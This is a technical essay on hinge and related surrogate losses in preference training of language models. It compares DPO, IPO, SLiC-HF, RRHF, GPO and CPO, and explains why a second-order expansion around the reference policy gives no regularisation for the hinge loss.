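# Hinge losses in preference training of language models: why local analysis fails and what can be proved instead

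## What does training on preference pairs involve?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons, each of which records which of two responses to a prompt somebody preferred. This stage usually comes after the model has been trained on a very large corpus to continue text and then on worked examples to answer requests. Comparisons take less work to collect than further worked examples, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

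A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l. The model being trained is called a policy, written π, and it assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y to a prompt. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a single number computed from the pairs. A hinge loss falls linearly as the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows, and stays at zero once that lead reaches a set size, called the margin. This shape causes a mathematical difficulty because the usual account of how preference training keeps a model near its starting point relies on the loss being curved at that point, and the hinge loss is a straight line there.

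### Reward and the cost of moving away

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a function r(y) that scores responses, to the preference pairs. They then train the policy to produce responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to restrain the policy during the second step. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

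The restraint is a reference policy π_ref, a fixed model from which training starts and from which it should not stray far. Normally it is the model as it stood after the worked examples. The distance from it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Here E_{y∼π} is the average over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. RLHF maximises expected reward minus a charge for distance,

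E_{y∼π} [ r(y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where the positive constant β sets how strongly the reference policy holds the model.

This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy according to reward,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / C,

where C is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

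r(y) = β log[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ] + β log C.

Substituting this expression for r(y) into the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves β log C − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π*. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give essentially this proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

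Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 73% when β = 1, 52% when β = 10, and above 99.99% when β = 0.1.

For a real language model nobody can compute C, since the sum runs over every text the model might produce. But C depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a preference pair share a prompt. Subtract the formula for one from the formula for the other and C drops out:

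r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β ( log[ π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ] − log[ π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] )

For any policy π, the bracket on the right is the gap, ρ, and β times the gap is the scaled gap, z = βρ. The policy's implicit reward for a response y is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so z is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. We can compute z from the probabilities of the two responses under π and π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues show that the substitution loses nothing of substance, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the preferences they imply nor the optimal policy.

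At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the gap ρ is 0 for every pair. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, a positive gap later in training means only that the ratio of π(y_w) to π(y_l) has risen above its value under the reference policy. The preferred response may still be the less likely of the two, and both may have lost probability.

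Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace this to the loss putting only one condition on two unknown probabilities. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, β is 1, and the target ratio is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet the target, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, which are both far below the reference probabilities. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which would give a ratio of 5.) Any loss that depends only on z has the same value for both outcomes.

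### Learning a reward is a classification problem

To fit a reward to comparisons one needs some link between scores and choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the common one:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. This restricts which combinations of preference rates the model can fit. If people prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four, the odds multiply, and the model implies that they prefer A to C nine times in ten. If they actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three rates, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent.

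*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as binary classification, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The input is a pair of responses (y₁, y₂), and the label is +1 if the rater chose y₁ and −1 if the rater chose y₂. The prediction is the sign of r(y₁) − r(y₂), and it is correct when the label times this difference is positive. That product always equals r(y_w) − r(y_l), so the natural aim is to make r(y_w) − r(y_l) positive on as many pairs as possible.

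Counting errors directly makes a poor training signal, because the count does not change at all under most small changes to the model. Statisticians have long replaced it with a surrogate loss, a function f of the difference that an optimiser can work on. The training objective for the reward is then the average of f(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Replace the reward difference with the scaled gap, and the reward model disappears:

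minimise E[ f(βρ) ], the average over preference pairs

This is the GPO family, named after the title of the paper by Tang and colleagues. They require f to slope downwards at zero so that training begins by favouring the preferred response. Otherwise f can be chosen freely, and decades of research on classification have produced many candidates.

### Three losses side by side

Three members of the family correspond to existing methods: Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

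| Loss | f(z) | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three losses fall between z = 0 and z = 1 but behave differently beyond that point. At z = 3, the logistic loss is still falling slowly, the squared loss has risen well above its value at z = 0, and the hinge loss is flat.

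DPO is derived from the Bradley-Terry model. Its loss is the negative logarithm of σ(z), the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. This loss keeps falling as z grows, so it has no minimum on a pair whose labels all favor the same response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Raters can all choose the same response even when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer one response and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three will agree about half the time.

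Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy. They replaced the reward with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn rival, which cannot exceed one. The resulting loss regresses the gap towards a fixed number, 1/(2τ), where τ is their regularisation constant. In the GPO notation the target is ρ = 1/β, so β corresponds to 2τ. With two equally likely responses and a unanimous preference, the preferred one ends at 73% for β = 1 and 52% for β = 10, exactly as if its reward were higher by 1. They also trained both methods on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison of each pair. DPO put all its probability on the winner at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the regularisation was strong. These examples are very small, with policies of three adjustable numbers, and they demonstrate the mechanism but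 not how large its effect is in a language model.

The hinge loss in the table is a translation of the SLiC loss into the notation of GPO, and it differs from the original. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) defines the hinge loss on the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, without π_ref, and adds a separate term to limit how far the model moves. Several other variants of the hinge are also in use.

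What can be proved about these functions depends on whether they are convex and whether they are smooth. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so its slope never decreases from left to right. A function is smooth, as the term is used here, if it has a derivative everywhere and the derivative has no jumps. The logistic and squared losses are convex and smooth. The hinge loss is convex but not smooth, because its slope is −1 everywhere to the left of z = 1 and 0 everywhere to the right, and it has no derivative at z = 1.

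Convexity here means that f is convex in z. The loss is generally not convex in a neural network's weights, whichever f is used. Some classification losses are not convex even in z. One example is the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^z)², which is not constant but stays between 0 and 1 for all z. A convex function that is bounded above on the whole real line must be constant, so Tang and colleagues are wrong to include the Savage loss in a list of convex losses.

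Tang and colleagues state an equivalence between the classification problem and the original RLHF problem: the policy that globally minimises E[f(βρ)] is the optimal KL-regularised policy for a reward function that globally minimises the corresponding reward loss. This assumes that the policy can take any form and that a minimiser exists. The logistic loss has no minimiser on unanimous pairs.

The second condition can fail badly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Any change in θ that makes the first response more likely than the third therefore makes the second, which is the best, the least likely. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other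 pair, DPO ended at probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the average reward fell from 1 to 0.895. IPO reduced it less, to 0.969. With ten comparisons of each pair, both methods raised the average reward. Real language models are far more flexible than this policy, but they still have restrictions, and real datasets do not compare all responses equally often.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

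The literature on preference losses uses the word "calibration" in three different senses, and the "C" in SLiC refers to one of them. Zhao and colleagues observed that a fine-tuned model's more probable outputs are often not its better ones, and that searching harder for probable text can make the text worse. Their calibration stage has the model generate several candidates, scores each by its similarity to a human-written target, and trains the model to rank the candidates in that order by probability. Calibration in this sense is a training procedure that aims for a correct ranking.

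A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Wills and colleagues read σ(z) as a predicted probability of preference. On that reading, a policy is calibrated if people choose y₁ in 70% of the cases where σ(z) is 0.7, and likewise for other values. A policy can rank pairs correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it assigns 99% to pairs on which people split 60 to 40.

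Learning theory applies the word to the loss. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if its minimiser, for each pair taken alone, always has the correct sign. Take a pair for which a fraction η of people prefer y₁, and let z be the scaled gap of y₁ over y₂. The expected logistic loss is smallest at z = log[η/(1 − η)], which is positive exactly when η is above one half, so the logistic loss qualifies. Wills and colleagues also state how much a small loss guarantees:

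shortfall in accuracy ≤ √( 2 × excess logistic loss )

The left side is the shortfall, which is the best achievable rate of agreement with raters minus the model's rate. The excess is the model's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. An excess of 0.02 therefore means the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points, and an excess of 0.005 means it is at most 10. The paper presents both facts as standard results of classification theory, carried over to preference pairs.

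The inequality holds for any predictor, but driving the excess loss to zero may require a predictor that can assign each pair of responses a value independently of the others. A policy cannot do this, because its scaled gaps are differences between the responses' scores. Wills and colleagues prove that when preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry pattern, some excess loss remains however large the model is, provided that the scores are bounded and the preferences meet further conditions.

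## Which hinge losses are in use, and when does each stop pushing?

The hinge loss is older than language models. Tang and colleagues trace it to support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the 1990s. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes of examples and prefers the boundary with the widest empty strip around it. It finds this boundary by requiring a lead of 1 on every example while keeping the weights small. Ranking support vector machines apply the idea to pairs. The better item must outscore the worse one by a margin m, and the loss is

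max(0, m − lead),

where the lead is the better item's score minus the worse item's.

A support vector machine's target lead of 1 is meaningful only because training also penalizes large weights. Without that penalty, the machine could reach any lead by multiplying all its weights by a constant. Preference training usually has no such penalty. Its hinge losses differ mainly in how they define the lead, and that definition determines where each loss stops pushing.

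The log-ratio of a pair is ℓ = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)], and ℓ_ref is the same quantity under the reference policy. A positive ℓ means the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The gap is ρ = ℓ − ℓ_ref.

### Losses that leave out the reference policy

The original SLiC uses the loss max(0, δ − ℓ), where the constant δ is the margin. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced its similarity-based rankings with human preferences and trained on

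max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_t).

The first term has its kink at ℓ = δ and does not contain π_ref. Some pairs came from a dataset of human comparisons. For others, the model wrote eight summaries of a document, and a second model trained on the human comparisons ranked them.

The second term, with weight λ, raises the probability of a target text y_t, which is either the human-written summary from the earlier training stage or the best of the model's own candidates. Zhao and colleagues include this term to keep the model near its starting point. It replaces a KL penalty, which would require a second copy of the model in memory. They report that a KL penalty had performed about equally well in the earlier SLiC work. Once ℓ passes δ, the ranking term stops pushing but the likelihood term keeps raising π(y_t), so the complete loss is never flat.

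*RePO* (2025) credits SLiC-HF with both the margin and the added term, but SLiC already had a margin and a regularising term in 2022. Zhao and colleagues call the margin δ in the formula above and β elsewhere, and set it to 1 in their experiments. This β is easy to confuse with DPO's β, but the two are unrelated and have opposite effects. Raising the margin makes the loss stop later, whereas raising β in max(0, 1 − βρ) makes it stop earlier.

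Yuan and colleagues set the margin to zero in RRHF, also from 2023. The loss for a pair is max(0, −ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the other response's (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss stops pushing once the preferred response's average is higher by any amount. RRHF also omits π_ref and adds a likelihood term, this time on the best response available.

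### Losses that measure the lead from the reference policy

The GPO version of the hinge, max(0, 1 − βρ), does contain π_ref. It reaches zero at ρ = 1/β, or equivalently ℓ = ℓ_ref + 1/β, so ℓ must rise by 1/β for every pair, whatever its starting value. With β = 1 the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) must grow by a factor of 2.7, and with β = 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000. Tang and colleagues leave out SLiC's likelihood term, so training stops once every pair has passed the kink.

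In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) give the same loss an adjustable margin α and call the result, max(0, α − βρ), DPO-Hinge. Its kink is at ρ = α/β. They count α as an extra setting to tune, but the loss equals α · max(0, 1 − (β/α)ρ), so changing α only changes the effective β and rescales the loss.

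The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, gives the two policies separate coefficients:

max(0, γℓ_ref − βℓ)

The kink is at ℓ = (γ/β)ℓ_ref. Cho includes the second coefficient, γ, because two reference policies can rank every pair identically but differ in how extreme their ratios are, and γ can compensate for that difference. With γ = 0, the loss is a zero-margin hinge on the raw log-probabilities and doesn't depend on the reference policy. With γ = β, the kink is exactly at the reference policy, so the loss is zero on every pair when training begins and, as Cho observes, almost no learning happens.

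Cho extends this conclusion to DPO itself, mistakenly describing its loss as very close to zero at the start of training. The logistic loss is 0.693 at z = 0, and its slope there is −1/2, half its steepest possible slope. Cho also argues that DPO learns mostly from pairs that the reference policy already ranks correctly. This is true of his hinge at the start of training when γ is larger than β, but DPO has γ = β, and its initial slope in z is the same for every pair.

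The choice of hinge can determine which response is more likely when the loss stops pushing. Suppose that for some pair ℓ_ref = −3, so the reference policy makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and let β = 1. The GPO hinge stops at ℓ = −2, where the rejected response is still more than seven times as likely. The SLiC-HF ranking term with δ = 1 keeps pushing until ℓ = +1, where the preferred response is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. If ℓ_ref is +3 instead, the SLiC-HF ranking term is zero from the start, while the GPO hinge keeps pushing until ℓ = +4.

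| Loss | Ranking term | Contains π_ref? | Kink | Stops at, if ℓ_ref = −3 | Stops at, if ℓ_ref = +3 | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | yes | ℓ = ℓ_ref + 1/β | −2 | +4 | none |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − ℓ) | no | ℓ = δ | +1 | already zero | likelihood of a target text |
| RRHF (responses of equal length) | max(0, −ℓ̄) | no | ℓ̄ = 0 | 0 | already zero | likelihood of the best response |
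| Cho's hinge, γ = β | max(0, γℓ_ref − βℓ) | yes | ℓ = ℓ_ref | already zero | already zero | none |

The GPO hinge reverses a wrong ranking whenever 1/β is larger than the reference policy's initial deficit, which here means any β below one third. With β = 0.1, it would move this pair from −3 to +7.

### A separate hinge for each response

Every ranking term so far depends only on a difference between the two log-probabilities, so it allows both to fall. Yao and colleagues try to prevent this by applying a hinge to each response separately. They start from Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a method that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2024 to control the two probabilities individually, and replace its smooth curves with

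max(0, m − βr(y_w)) + max(0, m + βr(y_l)).

APO-hinge-zero uses the implicit reward r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so it depends on the reference model π_ref. The loss has two kinks, one where the preferred response has gained enough probability relative to π_ref and the other where the rejected response has lost enough.

The position of the kinks is unclear. The paper sets m = 1 and β = 0.1, and its formulas multiply by β twice, once inside r and once outside. Read literally, the formulas put the kinks at log[π/π_ref] = 100 for the preferred response and −100 for the rejected one. If the second β is a slip, the kinks are at 10 and −10. Yao and colleagues also write that the gradient vanishes once |r| reaches m/β. The absolute value cannot be right, because a preferred response that has lost probability stays on the sloped part of its hinge however far it falls.

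While both hinges are on their sloped parts, their sum is 2m − β(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), which again depends only on the difference, so treating them separately has no effect until one hinge goes flat. Yao and colleagues observed that most examples stayed on the slope throughout training with β = 0.1, but that with β of 1 or more, many went flat within a few iterations and learning stalled. They responded with a variant that replaces max(0, t) with log(1 + e^t), which has no kink and never becomes completely flat.

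The same paper contains a hybrid of hinge and logistic loss, which subtracts a constant c from the logistic loss and sets any negative result to zero. With no allowance for mislabelled pairs, this loss has the same curvature as DPO's up to a kink at z = −log(e^c − 1) and is flat beyond it. For c = 0.1, the kink is at z = 2.25.

A loss can also go flat without a kink. The truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − z)², one of the candidates listed in the GPO paper, goes flat at z = 1 like the ordinary hinge, but its slope shrinks gradually to zero as z approaches 1.

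### Smooth losses with a margin

SimPO and ODPO both have a margin in their formulas, yet neither ever stops pushing. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops π_ref, uses average log-probabilities per token as RRHF does, and subtracts a constant margin γ inside the logistic loss:

−log σ(βℓ̄ − γ)

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep π_ref and let the margin vary from pair to pair. Their loss, ODPO, is

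−log σ(z − Δ),

where the offset Δ grows with the difference in quality between the two responses. For summaries, they computed it from the scores that people had given. Setting every offset to zero gives DPO again. There is a probabilistic reading of the formula. If each implicit reward carries independent random noise of a particular kind (a Gumbel distribution), then σ(z) is the probability that the preferred response comes out ahead, and σ(z − Δ) is the probability that it comes out ahead by more than Δ.

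The offset shifts the logistic curve sideways without changing its shape, so the loss keeps pushing after z reaches Δ, the lead that Amini and colleagues say the preferred response must have. The slope at Δ is −1/2, and three units further on it is still about −0.05.

### Is DPO a softened hinge with the wrong target?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use the hinge to criticise DPO. They divide DPO's loss by β and let β grow without limit:

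(1/β) log(1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ_ref))) → max(0, ℓ_ref − ℓ)

The limit is Cho's hinge with γ = β, up to a constant factor. Its target is ℓ_ref, which is negative whenever the reference policy favours the rejected response. On this reading, DPO is a softened margin loss, and a policy can achieve a low loss while still ranking the pair wrongly.

The limit describes DPO poorly at ordinary settings. At ℓ = ℓ_ref, the expression on the left equals 0.693/β, which is 6.9 for β = 0.1, while the hinge is zero. DPO also keeps pushing at ℓ_ref for every finite β.

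The paper's main theorem does not rely on the limit. Let Δr be the true reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective of RLHF has the log-ratio

ℓ* = ℓ_ref + Δr/β.

The optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if ℓ_ref > −Δr/β. With ℓ_ref = −3, β = 1 and Δr = 2, ℓ* is −1, so the optimal policy still favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the data. They argue that where it fails, DPO can get stuck with ℓ between ℓ_ref and zero, because the slope of its loss shrinks as ℓ rises. For a pair that starts at ℓ = −3 with β = 1, the size of the slope in z drops from 0.5 to 0.05 by the time ℓ reaches zero.

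They checked the inequality on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that 45.5% of preference pairs violate it at β = 0.1. Across pairs, ℓ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20, which implies a mean reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the better response 50.5% of the time at that difference, barely above chance. The rewards used to calculate the 45.5% figure are therefore probably on too small a scale.

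A larger scale would lower the count, but perhaps not by much. If Δr averaged 1, the threshold for ℓ_ref would move to about −10, and if ℓ_ref is roughly normally distributed, about 37% of pairs would still fall below it. Much of the spread may reflect length, since each additional token lowers a response's total log-probability. The hinges would also treat such widely spread data differently. For a pair that starts at −47, the SLiC-HF ranking term with δ = 1 would push through 48 units and stop at 1, while the GPO hinge with β = 0.1 would push through 10 and stop at −37.

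The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average of ℓ over the preference pairs to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is DPO's with an extra margin:

−log σ( β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) − γ[1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)] )

In the exact derivation, the bracket contains probabilities under the unknown optimal policy. Yang and colleagues replace that policy with π_ref. They also derive a value of γ above which the optimum has ℓ > 0 on every pair.

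The bracket is hard to take literally, because a long response can easily have a log-probability of −100, which makes 1/π_ref about 10^43. With γ = 0.25, the value in the paper's experiments, the loss would be a straight line over any range that training could reach. The experiments presumably used normalised probabilities, for example per token, but the printed algorithm has no such step. The paper's bound on the error from substituting π_ref also requires γ to be at most β/(2e), which is 0.018 for β = 0.1, and usually far less.

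Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter method, E-CPOC, from the hard requirement that ℓ be at least γ on every pair. Apart from some smoothing, it centres the logistic curve on the larger of ℓ_ref and γ. For the pair with ℓ_ref = −3 and γ = 1, the centre is at +1, where the SLiC-HF ranking term stops. They report no experiments with E-CPOC.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, CPO did somewhat better than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, CPO won 32.6% against 28.9%, and the 90% intervals narrowly miss overlapping. The difference was much larger when they first degraded the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this, CPO reached 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 17.2%, as scored by a newer judge.

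Yang and colleagues removed the negative targets from DPO's loss by replacing every negative ℓ_ref with zero, changing nothing else. This version reached 23.9%, while CPO reached 34.0% with the same judge. Neither method has negative targets, so negative targets cannot explain the ten-point difference.

The theorem has a more basic problem. The formula for ℓ* describes the optimum of RLHF, so if that optimum ranks a pair wrongly, the KL penalty is the cause. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of ℓ*. They argue instead that the methods differ because DPO's loss always falls as ℓ rises, so DPO pushes ℓ towards infinity while RLHF settles at ℓ*. But this happens on every pair whose labels all favour the same response, including pairs that satisfy the inequality. Their proof that a violation breaks the equivalence takes one violating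 pair, raises ℓ slightly above ℓ*, and notes that DPO's loss falls. It doesn't use the violation after choosing the pair, so the same argument would disprove the equivalence in the cases where the theorem asserts it.

What decides the matter is whether the labels are unanimous. Suppose Δr = 1, so that under the Bradley-Terry model 73% of people prefer y_w, and suppose the data contain both verdicts in that proportion. The average DPO loss on the pair is

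0.73 log(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.27 log(1 + e^z),

which is smallest at z = 1. With β = 1 and ℓ_ref = −3 this means ℓ = −2, which is exactly the RLHF optimum, even though the pair violates the inequality.

The objection is therefore to the KL-regularised objective, and both DPO and the GPO hinge inherit it. The GPO hinge also stops at ℓ = −2 on this pair, because the objective prescribes a shift of 1/β for a reward difference of 1. Developers who need the preferred response to be the more likely one outright can lower β or start from a better reference policy. They can also set an absolute threshold, as SLiC-HF does, instead of targeting the KL-regularised optimum.

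## Why does the expansion around the reference policy fail for the hinge loss?

RLHF includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. The loss E[f(βρ)] has no such term, yet minimising it still keeps the model near π_ref to some extent. Tang and colleagues explain this with a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss around ρ = 0, where training starts. The expansion splits the loss into a reward for favouring the preferred responses and a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The size of the penalty depends on the curvature of f at zero, and the hinge loss has no curvature there.

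### Where a smooth loss gets its penalty

If f has two derivatives at zero, then f(z) ≈ f(0) + f'(0)z + ½f''(0)z² for small z. Substituting z = βρ and averaging over the preference pairs gives

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0)β E[ρ] + ½ f''(0)β² E[ρ²]

The first term is a constant. The second falls as the average gap grows, because f'(0) is negative for every loss in the GPO family, so it favours shifting probability from rejected responses to preferred ones. The third term is zero under the reference policy, where every gap is zero. If f''(0) > 0, it is positive whenever any gap is nonzero, and because it grows with the square of the gap, it eventually outweighs the second term.

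For the logistic loss, the expansion is 0.693 − z/2 + z²/8. At z = 1 it gives 0.318, close to the true value of 0.313. At z = 3 it gives 0.318 again, although the true loss has fallen to 0.049, because the parabola turns upwards at z = 2 while the logistic loss keeps falling. The expansion is accurate when z = βρ is small, whereas Tang and colleagues state the condition as small ρ. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches z = 1 only when its gap ρ is 10.

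Completing the square shows what the expanded loss aims for. For a single pair,

f(0) + f'(0)βρ + ½f''(0)β²ρ² = [f'(0)²/(2f''(0))] (β'ρ − 1)² + constant, with β' = β |f''(0)/f'(0)|

The constant and the positive factor in front of the square don't depend on the policy, so minimising the expanded loss is the same as minimising E[(β'ρ − 1)²], which is the IPO loss with β' in place of β. Every pair has the same target gap, 1/β'. Tang and colleagues take the curvature ratio, |f''(0)/f'(0)|, as the relative strength of regularisation.

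One line of the derivation averages the differences between the gaps and their target before squaring, when it should square them first. With that formula, two pairs with gaps of 11/β' and −9/β' would have a combined loss of zero, because their average equals the target, 1/β'. The last line of the derivation has the correct form.

The target is relative to the reference policy, as it is for the GPO hinge. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model can therefore have zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. The local expansion extends this point to other smooth losses. For a pair with β = 0.1 and ℓ_ref = −15, the squared loss has a ratio of 1 and a target of ℓ = −5, which leaves the rejected response more likely. The logistic loss has a ratio of ½, so the target of its expansion is ℓ = +5.

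### How the quadratic term relates to KL divergence

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, IPO has exactly one optimal policy because of its quadratic term. Suppose a policy assigns each response a score, called a logit, and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The gap is then a difference of two logits plus a constant. The IPO loss is a sum of squares of such differences plus linear terms, so it curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same number to all the logits, which leaves the policy unchanged. Their proof requires the pairs to cover every response that the reference policy can produce, and no others.

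*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a counterexample with incomplete coverage, in which the reference policy produces only the first two of three responses. The IPO loss fixes the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂) but does not constrain π(y₃). A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving almost all its probability to y₃, which makes its KL divergence from π_ref infinite.

A language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be finite, but it can still be large. Suppose π_ref assigns probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 to three responses, and the data compare only the first two. A policy that reaches ρ = 1 and leaves the third response at 0.01 has a KL divergence of 0.11. If it instead raises the third response to 0.99, still with ρ = 1, the divergence is 4.5, but the quadratic term is the same.

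The two penalties agree more closely when the responses in the pairs come from the policy itself. Tang and colleagues state that in this case the gradient of ½E[ρ²], with the sampled responses held fixed, equals the gradient of the KL divergence. They drop a factor of two when differentiating the square, so the correct coefficient is ¼, and ½E[ρ²] is about twice the KL divergence near the reference policy.

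With this correction the curvature ratio has a direct interpretation. Suppose the responses come from π_ref, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward differences are small. Up to a constant and a positive factor, minimising the expanded loss then means maximising

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − 2β |f''(0)/f'(0)| KL(π, π_ref)

For the logistic loss, the ratio is ½ and the penalty coefficient is β, so this is the RLHF objective. For the squared loss, the coefficient is 2β. If the ratio were zero, there would be no penalty.

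### The ratio for six losses

Multiplying a loss by a constant does not change its curvature ratio, so we can use the ratio to compare losses of different scales. The last column gives the gap at which each loss reaches its lowest value on a pair whose labels all favour the same response.

| Loss | f'(0) | f''(0) | Curvature ratio | Target gap from the expansion | Where the loss itself is lowest |
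|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, (z − 1)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1/β | 1/β |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − z)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1/β | 1/β and beyond |
| Exponential, e^(−z) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/β | nowhere, always falling |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−z)) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/β | nowhere, always falling |
| Savage, 1/(1 + e^z)² | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2/β | nowhere, always falling |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 1/β and beyond |

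Only the squared loss matches its expansion everywhere, because it is already quadratic. The truncated quadratic matches its expansion up to the target, but past that point the loss is flat while the expansion rises again, so only the expansion pulls back a pair that has overshot. The exponential, logistic and Savage losses have no finite target, but their expansions give one. The expansion of the hinge loss gives no finite target, although the gradient of the loss itself becomes zero at 1/β.

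The expansion of the logistic loss is more accurate on pairs where opinion is more evenly divided. When 73% of people prefer one response, the expected loss is lowest at z = 1, and the expansion puts the minimum at 0.92. When 95% prefer it, the true minimum is at 2.94, and the expansion puts it at 1.8. Divided opinion doesn't help with the hinge loss, because for any majority, however small, the expansion is a downward-sloping straight line with no minimum.

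Tang and colleagues also explain regularisation by the loss's behaviour at large z. They group the hinge with the squared loss as a strong regulariser because both stop raising the gap, and they advise using a larger β with the logistic loss to match them. The curvature ratio would instead make the hinge the weakest regulariser of the six losses. In their experiments, the KL divergence for the hinge falls between those for the squared and logistic losses.

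### When the kink is a full margin away

Tang and colleagues say only that the expansion "does not work natively" for SLiC, whose hinge loss is non-smooth. Later theory still includes the hinge in the GPO family, so the reason for the failure should be stated exactly. For example, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) adopts GPO as its general formulation and lists the hinge as a special case.

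The kink of max(0, 1 − z) is at z = 1, and training starts at z = 0. At the starting point the hinge has derivatives of every order. The first is −1 and the others are zero, so the expansion is

E[f(βρ)] = 1 − β E[ρ], as long as no pair has passed z = 1

The local expansion is exact for the hinge loss up to the kink, so it describes the hinge better than it describes the logistic loss. But it has no quadratic term, so β' = 0 and the target gap 1/β' is infinite. Completing the square is also impossible, because it requires dividing by f''(0), which is zero.

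Beyond the kink, the exact formula needs one more term:

max(0, 1 − z) = 1 − z + max(0, z − 1)

The last term replaces the quadratic penalty. It is zero until the pair reaches its margin, then cancels any further reward. The derivatives at z = 0 do not depend on it, so adding third- or fourth-order terms to the expansion would not help.

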